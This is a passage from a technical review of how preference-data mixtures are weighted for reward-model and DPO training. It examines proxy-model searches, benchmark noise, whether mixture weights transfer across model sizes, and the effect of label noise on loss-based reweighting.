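All of the methods use gradients to train the proxies. The fourth column shows which methods also need a gradient of the target with respect to the weights, and only FastMix does. This requirement matters when the goal is a good policy after RLHF. RegMix and ADMIRE-BayesOpt can use any number as the result of a run, including a win rate from human judges. DoReMi cannot use a win rate. The mixing laws could be fitted to win rates, but their formulas describe losses, and a win rate may not follow the same curve.

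The runs for RegMix and the laws can all happen at the same time, given enough machines. Bayesian optimisation needs the results of each run, or each small batch of runs, before it can choose the next.

Proxy runs also save less compute with preference data than in pretraining. RegMix's 512 runs took little compute because the proxies were a thousand times smaller than the final model and trained on a twenty-fifth of the data. A reward model trains on so few pairs that the proxy's data can't be cut much, and the proxy has to be a capable language model. If a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy and a 7-billion-parameter final model each go once through the same pairs, the proxy run takes about a fourteenth of the final run's compute. Twenty proxy runs then take as much compute as about 1.4 final runs, and 512 would take as much as nearly 37. But the final run is itself short by pretraining standards.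 With the compute for 140 proxy runs, a developer could try ten mixtures directly on the 7-billion-parameter model and would not need the weights to transfer from a smaller one.

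## What comparisons of hand-set preference mixtures show

An automated search is only worth its compute if some mixtures do clearly better than the ones a developer would try anyway. Several studies give an idea of how large the differences between mixtures are. In these studies, researchers chose the datasets or ratios by hand, trained a model on each choice and compared the results.

### One dataset at a time

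In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on one public preference dataset at a time. Which dataset looked best depended on the test. Arena 100k consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Training on it gave a score of 69.4 on the human preference part of PPE, a reward model benchmark, but only 52.2 on RewardBench 2. Training on the preference mix for OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, gave 63.1 and 66.7. The Arena data was 6.3 points ahead on PPE and 14.5 behind on RewardBench 2. In a weighted average of the two scores, it would win only if PPE counted for about 70% or more.

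The likely reason is that this part of PPE also uses votes from Chatbot Arena, so the training data and the test reflect the tastes of similar people. RewardBench 2 mostly checks for objective faults, such as factual errors and ignored instructions. The scales also differ, because a RewardBench 2 question usually has one good answer among four, so guessing would score about 25.

Benchmarks agree only loosely on the reward models that a developer might actually use, so a search would find different weights depending on which benchmark it used as the target set. Malik and colleagues do report correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 among five benchmark scores across 17 reward models, but three of those models were deliberately trained on flipped labels and do poorly on nearly everything. Without these three, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the human preference part of PPE falls from 0.89 to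 about 0.46.

Better data can make a large difference. A Skywork reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 71.8 on RewardBench 2 after training on about 80,000 pairs, and its successor scored 84.1 after training on 26 million. However, Liu and colleagues had people and language models check, relabel and filter the larger set, so the 12-point gain is weak evidence about how the sources' shares of the mixture affect the score.

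### Noise from the test and from training

If a model orders a fraction p of n test pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 2 points on 500 pairs and 1 point on 2,000. The standard error of the difference between two models is 1.4 times as large if they are tested on separate sets of pairs. Even with 2,000 pairs each, a lead of 2 points could easily be luck.

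Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that only model A is right on 5.5% of the pairs and only model B is right on 4.5%. A leads by 1 percentage point, and the standard error of that lead is about √(0.10/n) for n pairs. With 2,000 pairs, that is 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 points if each model were tested on a separate set of 2,000. The lead would equal two standard errors with about 4,000 shared pairs, or with separate sets of more than 16,000 pairs each.

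Using more test pairs doesn't reduce the randomness in training, which comes from things like the order of the data. Malik and colleagues report two pairs of runs with the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of epochs within each pair. One pair scored 60.0 and 59.1, and the other 72.9 and 71.9. This suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points per run, though two pairs give only a very rough estimate.

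RewardBench 2 scores are also noisier than a simple average over its 1,865 prompts would be, because the overall score gives six domains equal weight. The 102 prompts in the "Ties" domain, which have several right answers, together count as much as the 495 in the largest domain. For a model that scores around 73, the standard error of the overall score is about 1.2 points.

### Adding one mix to another

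Malik and colleagues also made the most useful comparison for reward models, using two existing preference mixes. The Tulu mix has about 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mix has 80,000 pairs selected from older datasets. The table gives the best RewardBench 2 score for each combination of data and starting model.

| Starting model | Tulu mix | Skywork mix | Both | Lead of both over the better mix |
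|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 1.5 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 2.7 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 8.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 2.3 |

The combination scores higher in all five comparisons. A lead of 1.5 points would be weak evidence on its own, but five leads in the same direction are more convincing, even though all the models were tested on the same prompts. Qwen's 8.8-point gain is less reliable than its size suggests, because about 7.4 of those points come from ties and precise instruction following, two domains with only 262 prompts between them.

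The differences within domains are much larger than the noise. The Tulu mix beats the Skywork mix on factuality by 8.5 to 12.9 points for all five starting models, while Skywork wins by 7 to 22 points on "focus", which tests whether an answer addresses the question. When trained on both mixes, the Tulu 8B SFT model keeps nearly all of the Tulu mix's advantage in factuality and most of Skywork's in focus. This is a good reason to include both sources, but it doesn't establish how much weight each should have, because Malik and colleagues added the second mix to the first instead of replacing part of one with the other. The combination has about 350,000 pairs, 77% of them from Tulu, and a different ratio might have done better or worse. They also report that using only part of either mix lowered the scores, so a search that discards data to reach its target proportions could lose more than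 it gains.

Training settings can matter more than the choice of mix. With the Tulu mix and the Tulu 8B SFT model, scores ranged from 49.8 to 63.5 when only the learning rate and number of epochs changed. Each score in the table is the best over several settings and seeds, so a mix that was tried more times would have had more chances of a high score. A search that uses one learning rate throughout may select whichever mix suits that rate.

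The order of the two mixes reverses when they are judged by the policies trained with their reward models. In the policy experiments by Malik and colleagues, two reward models trained only on Skywork data scored 65.6 and 66.7 on RewardBench 2, and their policies averaged 58.5 and 57.0 on other benchmarks. Six reward models trained only on correctly labelled Tulu data scored no higher than 60.0 on RewardBench 2, but their policies averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The policies were trained on prompts from the Tulu mix, so this result fits the earlier finding about similar prompts. The best reward model mixture may therefore depend on the prompts that the developer plans to use for policy training.

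### Selecting pairs within the sources

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open DPO datasets with all training settings held constant. TuluDPO had the best average over 14 benchmarks for both main starting models, at 54.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and 59.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The other four datasets scored between 50.2 and 52.1 with Llama and between 57.0 and 58.5 with Qwen. The datasets differ in size as well as content, so a lower score does not necessarily mean worse preference pairs.

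A dataset can also affect two starting models of similar size differently. Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming tasks, gave the best programming results for both Llama and Qwen. But it also cut Llama's accuracy on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1, while Qwen's went from 59.2 to 59.6. A share of this dataset that works well for Qwen might therefore be too high for Llama, so using a proxy from a different model family looks risky even when the two models are similar in size.

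Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture called UltraMix by choosing individual pairs from all five datasets. A language model rated the prompts for quality and difficulty and sorted them by task, and a separate reward model scored both responses. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the reward model gave the preferred response the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some of the remaining labels are presumably wrong, but some of the disagreements must be the reward model's errors. UltraMix keeps pairs with good prompts, useful tasks and consistent scores. Djuhera and colleagues report that it is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and does better on key benchmarks.

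This selection effectively sets the example weight of each pair to zero or one. It also changed the shares of the five datasets, but nobody tested those shares without the filtering. The UltraMix results suggest that much of the possible gain comes from removing bad pairs within a source.

### Changing a ratio

In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of preference data to reasoning problems. They trained a single 7-billion-parameter model both to answer questions and to judge answers, using these two sources and open-ended instructions. With equal amounts of preference and reasoning data and no instructions, the model scored 85.15 on RewardBench. With a 2:1 ratio, which made preference data two thirds of the mixture, it scored 85.31.

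The average changed little, but its four parts changed more. Reasoning rose by 2.8 points and ordinary chat by 1.1, while difficult chat fell by 1.9 and safety by 1.4. Some of this is probably noise, since a score near 87% on the 740 safety prompts has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Using equal amounts of reasoning and instruction data, with no preference data, reduced the average to 62.39.

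This pattern resembles the flat optimum in the earlier two-source example, where performance drops sharply at one edge and changes little in the middle. But two ratios are too few to show the shape of the curve. Lu and colleagues also pooled five preference datasets without testing different weights among them, so their result concerns only how much preference data to use. The share given to each dataset could still matter more.

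### When the length of a judgement changes the weights

Generative reward models write out a judgement before naming the better response. Their training loss often averages over tokens, so a domain with long judgements gets more weight than its share of the prompts. If domain d has a share q_d of the prompts and an average judgement length of T_d tokens, its effective weight is

q_d T_d / Σ_j q_j T_j

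In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) observed that a domain's share of training tokens can differ widely from its share of prompts. They trained specialist judges for mathematics, code and safety, and used them to teach one general judge by scoring every token it wrote. Each domain supplied a third of the prompts, but mathematics produced 63.3% of the tokens, code 22.0% and safety 14.8%, so the average mathematics judgement was over four times as long as the average safety one. To correct for this, the training program multiplies the signal on each token by the domain's target share divided by its actual share of tokens. With the overall figures, the multipliers would be about 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety.

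Without the correction, average accuracy was 3.4 points lower on code, 2.5 points lower on safety, and almost unchanged on mathematics. The evidence that the correction helps is fairly good for safety, since accuracy fell on all four tests without it. For code, about 2.4 of the 3.4 points come from JudgeBench, which has only 73 code questions. The model got 50 of them right with the correction and 43 without it. On the largest code test, with 8,866 items, accuracy was 0.15 points higher without the correction.

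Ordinary reward models avoid this problem because the Bradley-Terry loss gives one number per pair, whatever the length. But it may well affect URPO, where Lu and colleagues removed the term that adjusts for output length. If solutions to reasoning problems are longer than lists of scores, as seems likely, their 1:1 ratio gave preference data less than half the weight. The problem could also make weights transfer less well to a larger model. If the larger model writes longer judgements in only one domain, the same nominal weights will have a different effect, so a developer would do better to fix the shares of tokens than the shares of prompts.

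### How much a search could gain

Of these comparisons, the test of the length correction comes closest to testing mixture weights directly, because it changed the weights and kept the data the same. Changing the weights from about 63, 22 and 15% to equal thirds raised the average over 12 tests by 1.9 points, or by 1.2 points without the 73 JudgeBench questions. A gain of one or two points over a reasonable hand-set mixture therefore seems plausible, and the gain could be larger where the starting mixture gives little weight to a domain in the target set.

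Noise alone can produce apparent gains of this size. If 20 mixtures are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. The earlier figures imply noise with a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points for 2,000 shared pairs and one training run per mixture. If the mixtures' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest-scoring of the 20 will appear 1.9 points better than the average mixture but will be only about 0.5 points better.

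A surrogate reduces this problem because it pools the results of many runs instead of relying on the luckiest one, but its predicted best can still be too optimistic. Retraining the chosen mixture and the hand-set one several times each, then comparing them on pairs not used in the search, corrects for this. If training noise is 0.7 points per run, four runs of each mixture would reduce the noise's contribution to the standard error of the difference to about 0.5 points.

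These studies offer little evidence on whether a good mixture for a small model is also good for a large one. The exception is Malik and colleagues, who also used the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu SFT. Adding the Skywork mix to the Tulu mix raised the RewardBench 2 score by 4.7 points at 8 billion parameters and by 6.0 at 70 billion. A developer who tested both mixtures on the small model would therefore have picked the better one for the large model, but this comparison covers only two mixtures, and their scores were several points apart.

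## Whether weights found on small models hold for large ones in pretraining

Researchers have tested transfer far more often in pretraining than with preference data, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Someone who says that a proxy model's weights transfer to the final model could be making any of three claims:

- The weights beat a baseline: the final model does better with them than with some other mixture, such as the developer's usual one.
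- The ranking holds: if one mixture beats another on the proxy, it also beats it on the final model.
- The best mixture stays the best: no other mixture would serve the final model better than the proxy's winner.

An exact match in ranking would guarantee that the best mixture stays the best, but a close match does not. Suppose the proxy ranks five mixtures A, B, C, D, E and the final model ranks them B, A, C, D, E. The usual measure of agreement, the Spearman rank correlation, is

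1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of mixtures and d is the difference between a mixture's two ranks. A and B each move by one place, so Σ d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, although the proxy's winner is no longer the best. If D and E had swapped instead, the correlation would also be 0.9 and A would still be the best. And if the final model's order were A, E, D, C, B, the correlation would be exactly zero, yet a developer who trusted the proxy would have picked the right mixture.

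Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between mixtures. If mixture A is better on the small model but B is better on the large one by only 0.001 in loss, choosing A does no significant harm. Developers most need to know how much worse the final model does with the proxy's choice than with its own best mixture, but few studies measure this because it requires a second search at the final size. Driss and colleagues, for example, took weights from a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model to models with up to 7 billion parameters, but did not search for weights at the larger sizes.

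### Evidence that transferred weights beat a baseline

In DoReMi, the best-known case, Xie and colleagues found weights for the Pile with 280-million-parameter models and used those weights to train a model of 8 billion parameters, about 30 times larger. Its average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 points higher than that of a model trained with the Pile's default weights, and it reached that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

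The Pile's default weights were a fairly weak baseline, since the dataset's creators had set them by rules of thumb. On the GLaM dataset, the baseline weighted all domains equally, and the first round of DoReMi reached about the same accuracy. The second round did as well as weights that GLaM's developers had tuned on downstream tasks, including the tasks used in the evaluation.

Xie and colleagues also varied the size of the proxy while keeping the final model at 8 billion parameters. The table gives the final model's loss per token, both averaged over the 22 domains and for the worst domain.

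| Proxy used to find the weights | Average loss at 8B | Worst domain's loss at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (default weights) | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 70M | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 150M | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 280M | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 1B | 1.54 | 1.58 |

All four sets of weights beat the default on every domain. The weights from the 1-billion-parameter proxy did no better on average than those from the 70-million-parameter proxy, so a proxy closer in size to the final model does not always give better weights.

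The likely reason is that DoReMi's training procedure worked badly at that size. The 1-billion-parameter proxy ended with an average loss of 2.02, against 1.87 for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the default weights. At 280 million parameters, the proxy did slightly better than the ordinary model, with 2.27 against 2.32. Xie and colleagues suspect the problem is that the proxy applies the weights by multiplying the loss, whereas the final model applies them through sampling. The larger proxy also moved most of the extra weight to a different collection of web text, OpenWebText2 instead of Pile-CC, and they take this as a sign that the search can settle on several different solutions. Changing the proxy's size can therefore change how well the search works, so a failed search may be mistaken for a failure of the weights to transfer.

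When the proxy and the final model were the same size, the final model reached the baseline's accuracy about four times faster on average, compared with 2.6 times faster when a 280-million-parameter proxy was used for an 8-billion-parameter model. Xie and colleagues offer this as a rough indication of how much benefit is lost by using a small proxy. The comparison is very rough because the same-size runs used models with at most 1 billion parameters.

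In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) search for data mixtures for mid-training, a stage after general pretraining in which a model trains on selected high-quality data. They train one specialist model on each category of data and average the specialists' parameters in various proportions. They then use the averaged models' benchmark scores to predict how models trained on data mixed in the same proportions would rank. This is reasonable for short training runs because, to a first approximation, averaging the parameters and mixing the data both add up the same gradients with the same weights.

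The mixture Wang and colleagues found with an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 58.4 at that size, against 57.9 for a mixture their data team had tuned by hand. It also beat the hand-tuned mixture on a 16-billion-parameter model. However, both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and both use 1.4 billion. The larger model therefore has twice as many parameters but does roughly the same computation per token. Wang and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.92 over 12 mixtures, but this compares averaged models with trained ones at a single size, so it is not evidence of transfer to a larger model.

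### Evidence that the ranking holds

RegMix depends on rank invariance, Liu and colleagues' term for the hypothesis that mixtures keep their relative order across model sizes and amounts of training. They tested it by taking the regressions fitted to the one-million-parameter proxies and predicting how new mixtures would rank on larger models. With the decision-tree regression, the rank correlation was 0.986 for 256 mixtures at 60 million parameters and 0.971 for 64 mixtures at 1 billion, where the models also trained on 25 times as many tokens. With ridge regression, the correlations were 0.893 and 0.880.

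Liu and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the mixture that the regression predicted to be best. It had a lower loss than any of the 64 other models of that size, which they had trained on randomly drawn mixtures. This is evidence that the best mixture stays the best for larger models, though only compared with those 64 mixtures.

Two features of the test made a high correlation easier to get. The target was the loss on a single domain, Pile-CC, which was also one of the training domains, so the share of Pile-CC in the mixture may explain much of the ranking. The mixtures also differed widely, and when many of them are terrible, a proxy can show a high correlation by separating those from the good ones, even if it cannot order the good ones. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual losses at 1 billion parameters was 0.94. If a developer had already narrowed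 the choice to mixtures whose predicted losses were spread a quarter as widely, and the errors were equally large everywhere, the correlation among those mixtures would be only about 0.58.

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test while preparing the pretraining data for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They split a web corpus into 24 topics and trained small proxy models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures. They scored each model by its loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte, averaged over 52 tasks. Proxies with 30 million parameters ranked the mixtures much as the 1-billion-parameter models did, with a correlation of 0.896. Proxies with 15 million did about as well, but at 1 million the correlation fell to about 0.73.

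This seems to contradict RegMix, which used proxies of one million parameters. In Olmix, Chen and colleagues found from RegMix's public code that its "1M" model has closer to 15 million. The two figures probably differ because Liu and colleagues leave out the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors), which make up most of a model this small. So proxies below some minimum size seem to stop being informative, even for plain text.

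The Olmix experiments also contain a direct example of a high correlation without a stable winner. Having fitted a surrogate to the 30-million-parameter runs, Chen and colleagues computed the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. They also computed two more cautious mixtures by adding a penalty on the distance from the natural proportions, those of the domains' sizes:

minimise (predicted loss of p) + λ Σ_i p_i log(p_i / p⁰_i)

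where p is the mixture, p⁰ the natural proportions and λ the strength of the penalty. By construction, the mixture with no penalty had the best predicted loss, followed by λ = 0.01 and then λ = 0.05. When they trained 1-billion-parameter models on all three, the most cautious mixture did best. They blame a combination of errors in the surrogate and differences between the model sizes, and the experiment can't separate the two. For a developer the remedy is the same either way, which is to stop somewhat short of the mixture that the search recommends.

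A second case from the same experiments involves a smaller gap. At 30 million parameters, fitting one surrogate per family of tasks gave better mixtures than fitting a single surrogate to the overall average. At 1 billion, the single surrogate did better, with a loss of 0.774 compared with 0.777. One would expect rankings to change first where the differences are this small.

### Instruction tuning

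ADMIRE-BayesOpt adds evidence from both pretraining and instruction tuning, the stage in which a pretrained model learns from examples of requests and good answers. For pretraining, Chen and colleagues reused the RegMix runs. Searching only among the smallest models, their method picked the mixture that was best among the candidates trained at 1 billion parameters, while a linear version of RegMix ended 0.3% lower. Because this result comes from a better search over the same runs, it does not independently confirm rank invariance.

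The instruction-tuning experiment is more relevant to reward models, because it starts from pretrained models (Qwen 2.5) and trains them on only 200,000 examples. A search that used only 0.5-billion-parameter models found a mixture that averaged 59.19 across the benchmarks when used to train a 7-billion-parameter model. A search run directly on 7-billion-parameter models reached 59.35, which is 0.16 points higher. Both mixtures beat the one that human experts had tuned for Tülu 3, the open training project that supplied the data. DoReMi's weights did worse than the experts' mixture, so whether a search beats that baseline depends on the search method.

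Which datasets mattered depended on model size. Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each of the 17 datasets affected each benchmark, and found that fewer were important at 7 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion. The pattern at 3 billion was much closer to that at 7 billion. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models have already learned more in pretraining and so depend less on the extra data, which would also explain why the gap between the best and worst mixtures was narrower at 7 billion. A narrower gap reduces both the harm from choosing poor weights and the potential gain from searching for better ones.

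### Evidence that the best mixture changes with size

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* gives both a theory and an experiment. The theory treats a model's parameters as a fixed capacity that training divides among types of content. If type i gets capacity m_i, its loss is C_i + A_i / m_i^a_i, and training chooses the division that minimises the weighted sum of these losses, subject to the m_i adding up to the model size M. With some approximations, this leads to a law for the loss on the target:

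L = C + Σ_i K_i / (s_i^α_i · M^β_i)

Here s_i is the share of content type i in the mixture, and C, K_i, α_i and β_i are coefficients to estimate. Model size M and the shares appear in the same term, so the best shares can depend on size, but only if the exponents β_i differ. If they were all equal, M would scale every term by the same factor and the best mixture would be the same for all sizes.

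In the simplest case, with two sources, one content type each and a common α, setting the derivative to zero gives

h / (1 − h) = (K₁/K₂)^(1/(1+α)) · M^((β₂−β₁)/(1+α))

where h is the share of source 1. As the model grows, the best mixture shifts towards the source whose loss falls more slowly with size. For example, let α be 0.5, β₂ − β₁ be 0.1 and the best share for the small model be 0.50. For a model 14 times larger, the best share is 0.54. Keeping the old share would raise the part of the loss above C by only 0.3%.

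The measurements suggest that the exponents differ. In a run on mathematics and knowledge data, going from a small to a large model improved knowledge 4.3 times as much as going from small to medium did. For mathematics the ratio was 2.4, so knowledge had more left to gain from extra size. According to the fitted law, the best share of knowledge data for a balanced set of benchmarks rises with model size, while the shares of mathematics and code fall. These trends were calculated from the formula, not found by a separate search at each size.

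The experiment fitted the law on mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million used per token) and tested the resulting mixture on a model with 55 billion (1.2 billion used per token). It compared this mixture with one taken unchanged from small models, mixtures from two earlier mixing laws, and the best of many hand-designed recipes tried on the large model itself. The last column below is a plain average that excludes HumanEval, a programming test whose standard error is about 4 points because it has only 164 problems.

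| Mixture at 55B | Weighted average of seven benchmarks | Plain average without HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed recipe | 0.496 | 0.525 |
| Taken unchanged from small models | 0.514 | 0.529 |
| Exponential mixing law | 0.519 | 0.551 |
| Law of Shukor and colleagues | 0.526 | 0.549 |
| Capacity-aware law | 0.532 | 0.551 |

On the weighted average, the mixture from small models beats the hand-designed one by 1.8 points and loses to the capacity-aware law by 1.8. By this measure, the weights transferred well enough to beat a baseline but did not remain the best. HumanEval accounts for most of the lead over the hand-designed recipe, which shrinks to about 0.4 points without it. All three laws still beat the small-model mixture by about 2 points without HumanEval, on the other six benchmarks. The laws differ little from one another.

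Model size may not explain the whole deficit. The paper cites DoReMi as the source of its size-agnostic method. DoReMi does not use benchmark scores, whereas the laws are used to choose the mixture with the best predicted benchmark scores. A cleaner test would fit one law, use it to compute the best mixture for a small model and for the large one, and train the large model on both mixtures.

A method that accounts for scale does not necessarily find a better mixture. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared several methods by training 1-billion-parameter models on 17 domains of the Pile. AutoScale, which extrapolates the best shares to a larger scale, averaged 46.15 over 13 benchmarks, compared with 48.22 for RegMix and 47.94 for DoReMi, which both assume that the weights carry over.

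### Different weights with similar results

In the same comparison, different weights worked about equally well, as the two-source example suggested they could. DoReMi gave Pile-CC a share of 0.61 and RegMix gave it 0.87, yet the two models scored only 0.28 points apart. (The DoReMi shares for Pile-CC and Wikipedia match those that Xie and colleagues published for all 22 domains, so they may not come from a new search.) Yuan and colleagues' method, ByDoRe, gave Pile-CC 0.59 and Wikipedia 0.31, and averaged 48.50 on the benchmarks. Training on Pile-CC alone gave 47.83. All four scored higher than the hand-set weights, at 45.75, and differed little from one another.

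Yuan and colleagues also report a case in which transfer failed outright. They restricted the data to two domains, GitHub and the Enron emails, and kept web text as the target. RegMix's weights averaged 33.15, well below the 37.72 of the hand-set weights and the 38.18 of DoReMi. They attribute the failure to rank invariance not holding for such data, and show domains whose order of importance reverses when the training data grows tenfold. However, the hypothesis of Liu and colleagues is about the order of mixtures, which could stay the same even if the order of domains changes.

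Repetition could also explain the failure. The Enron emails come to 1.76 gibibytes, or about half a billion tokens at four bytes per token. With half of the training tokens drawn from them, a proxy trained on 1 billion tokens would go through the emails about once. The final models trained on 150 billion tokens, so they would have gone through them about 160 times. The proxy runs could not have revealed any harm from that much repetition.

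Olmix handles this problem by capping repeats, as UniMax does, with the cap based on the length of the final run. The cap worked best when it limited only the choice of the final mixture and not the mixtures used to train the proxies. With a cap of four passes, this setup gave a loss of 0.765 at 1 billion parameters, compared with 0.775 when the cap applied only to the proxies' mixtures and 0.786 when it applied at both stages.

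### What carries over to reward models

Reward models should largely avoid the repetition problem. The proxy and the final model would normally train on the same number of pairs, so examples from a small source repeat equally often in both, although the larger model may memorise them sooner. The gap in size is also smaller, because the proxy has to be a pretrained language model. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters is a factor of 14, compared with a factor of a thousand in RegMix. The instruction-tuning results cover the same increase in size with the same kind of starting model, and using the small proxy made the results only slightly worse.

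Pretrained models of different sizes also start with different abilities, which could prevent transfer in a way that most of the pretraining experiments would not reveal. The following example is an argument rather than a finding. Suppose two long proofs are alike in style, but one has a mistake in the middle. A large model that can follow the proofs can learn to give the faulty one a lower score. If a small model cannot follow them, nothing it can detect in the two responses predicts the label. Its loss on new pairs of this kind stays near 0.693, the value for a coin flip, regardless of the source's share of the training data. At best it learns a shortcut, such as preferring the longer proof.

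The search cannot distinguish such a source from one with random labels. A surrogate fitted to the proxy runs would predict no benefit from it. DoReMi would measure little excess loss on it, because the reference model has not learned the pairs either. Both methods would probably give the source too little weight.

The harm could be much greater than in the earlier examples of a shifting optimum. In the invented example with two preference sources, the best mixture had an average loss of 0.5065. If source 2 consisted of hard pairs and the proxy's loss on them were 0.69 at every share, the search would put all the weight on source 1. The final model's average loss would then be 0.555, about 0.05 above the best. A flat optimum limits the harm from small changes in how fast a model learns a source, but not the harm from a source that the proxy cannot learn from at all.

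Chen and colleagues make a general version of this argument in ADMIRE-BayesOpt, warning that a small proxy will favour simple and moderately difficult examples over complex reasoning. Their results support it only modestly, since the loss was 0.16 points, though an average over many benchmarks could hide a larger loss on a few difficult ones. The bias could also go the other way, because a large model that can already judge the hard pairs before training needs fewer of them than the proxy does. The falling shares for mathematics and code in the capacity-aware law fit this possibility better than the idea that larger models always need more of the difficult material.

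Testing the argument would require training small and large reward models on the same series of mixtures. Mathematics problems with checkable answers would be a good source of hard pairs, because their labels are reliable and one can grade their difficulty by how often the small model solves them. The share of hard pairs could go from 0 to 50% in a few steps, with the total number of pairs fixed and the learning rate tuned separately for each model size. If the argument is right, accuracy on new hard pairs will stay near 50% for the small model at every share and rise with the share for the large one. If accuracy rises by similar amounts at both sizes, the argument is wrong for that source. Training on a copy of the source with shuffled labels should help neither model, which would confirm that the test distinguishes difficulty from noise.

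We want to estimate how much more the hard pairs help the large model than the small one. This is a difference between two differences, so it combines four averages, and random variation in training affects it more than a simple comparison. With the earlier rough estimate of 0.7 points of noise per run, four runs of each combination of model size and share of hard pairs would give a standard error of about 0.7 points, before counting the noise from a limited number of test pairs. An effect of 2 points would be detectable. Comparing only the two extreme shares would take 16 training runs, eight of them at the larger size.

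## Controlled experiments on DPO mixtures

Several methods for DPO change the source weights while the final model trains, usually by giving more weight to whichever source has the highest loss. The developer then doesn't have to find the weights on a small model first, which avoids the transfer problem. However, these methods require a sound measure of how badly the model is doing on each source, and label noise makes the raw loss a poor measure.

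### Label noise and the lowest reachable loss

Suppose that a random fraction ε of a source's labels are wrong and the rest are perfectly predictable. No model can tell from the responses which labels are wrong, so the best it can do on new pairs is to favour the truly better response by some margin M. Its expected loss is then

−(1 − ε) log σ(M) − ε log σ(−M)

The lowest value comes at M = log((1 − ε)/ε) and equals

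−(1 − ε) log(1 − ε) − ε log ε

With 5% of labels wrong, the best margin is 2.94 and the lowest loss is about 0.20. With 30% wrong, they are 0.85 and 0.61. Longer training can push the loss on the training pairs below these values, but only by memorising the wrong labels.

A rule that follows raw loss therefore keeps increasing the noisier source's weight. Once the model has learned both sources as well as it can, its loss is 0.20 on the clean source and 0.61 on the noisy one. An exponentiated update like DoReMi's, with a step size of 1, then multiplies the ratio of the noisy source's weight to the clean source's by about 1.5. Ten updates raise the noisy source's share of the weight from 50% to 98%. The worst-case loss stays at 0.61 even if the clean source's loss rises from 0.20 to 0.61, at which point the model gives the better response in a clean pair a probability of only about 0.55.

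Subtracting a reference model's loss, as DoReMi does, removes this floor. If the reference model has a loss of 0.20 on the clean source and 0.61 on the other, and the model in training has losses of 0.40 and 0.61, the excess losses are 0.20 and zero, so the weight moves to the clean source.

Corrado and colleagues justify excess loss on these grounds, as a measure of how much the model can still improve. But the argument holds only if the reference is close to the best possible model. If the reference has only reached a loss of 0.50 on the clean source, the excess falls to zero when the new model reaches 0.50, and the rule stops giving weight to that source even though its loss could still fall by 0.30. If the reference has memorised some of the wrong labels and reached 0.40 on the noisy source, an excess of 0.21 remains, which the new model can remove only by memorising those labels too.

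### Group robust preference optimisation

The raw-loss version for DPO came first. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, wanted to stop a large group of annotators from drowning out a small one. They divide the preference pairs into groups, add a description of the group to each prompt, and minimise the DPO loss of the worst group:

min over θ, max over g, of L_g(θ)

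The groups can be nationalities or teams within a company, but also tasks or topics, in which case they play the part of sources.

At each step, the program draws a group with probability proportional to its size and then a pair from that group. It multiplies the group's weight by exp(η × loss × N/N_g), where N is the total number of pairs and N_g the number in the group, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. The factor N/N_g makes up for small groups being drawn less often. The program then updates the model, multiplying the loss by the group's new weight.

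In simulations with two groups and 300 pairs, Ramesh and colleagues compared adaptive group weights with weighting each group inversely to its size. When the groups differed only in size, the simpler method did almost as well. When one group was harder to learn, the simpler method could not help, and the adaptive weights had a clearly lower worst-group loss. In some simulations, however, a variant with a squared loss had a lower worst-group loss than its ordinary counterpart but picked worse actions.

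They also trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The most popular answer in a country counted as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. Over five runs, adaptive weights raised accuracy for the country where the model was least accurate and narrowed the gap between countries. The two countries that gained weight were those on which the model had done worst before preference training. In this experiment, a high loss seems to have reflected something the model could learn. In a country where opinion is evenly split, it might instead reflect disagreement, which raises the lowest reachable loss just as wrong labels do.

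### How AutoMixAlign works

AutoMixAlign replaces raw loss with excess loss. Corrado and colleagues first train a specialist for each task by running DPO on that task's dataset alone. They record the specialist's loss on every pair in the dataset, then train a generalist on all the datasets. The generalist should match every specialist on its own task, so the objective is

min over θ, max over i, of the average over pairs z in source i of max{ L(θ, z) − L(θ_i, z), 0 }

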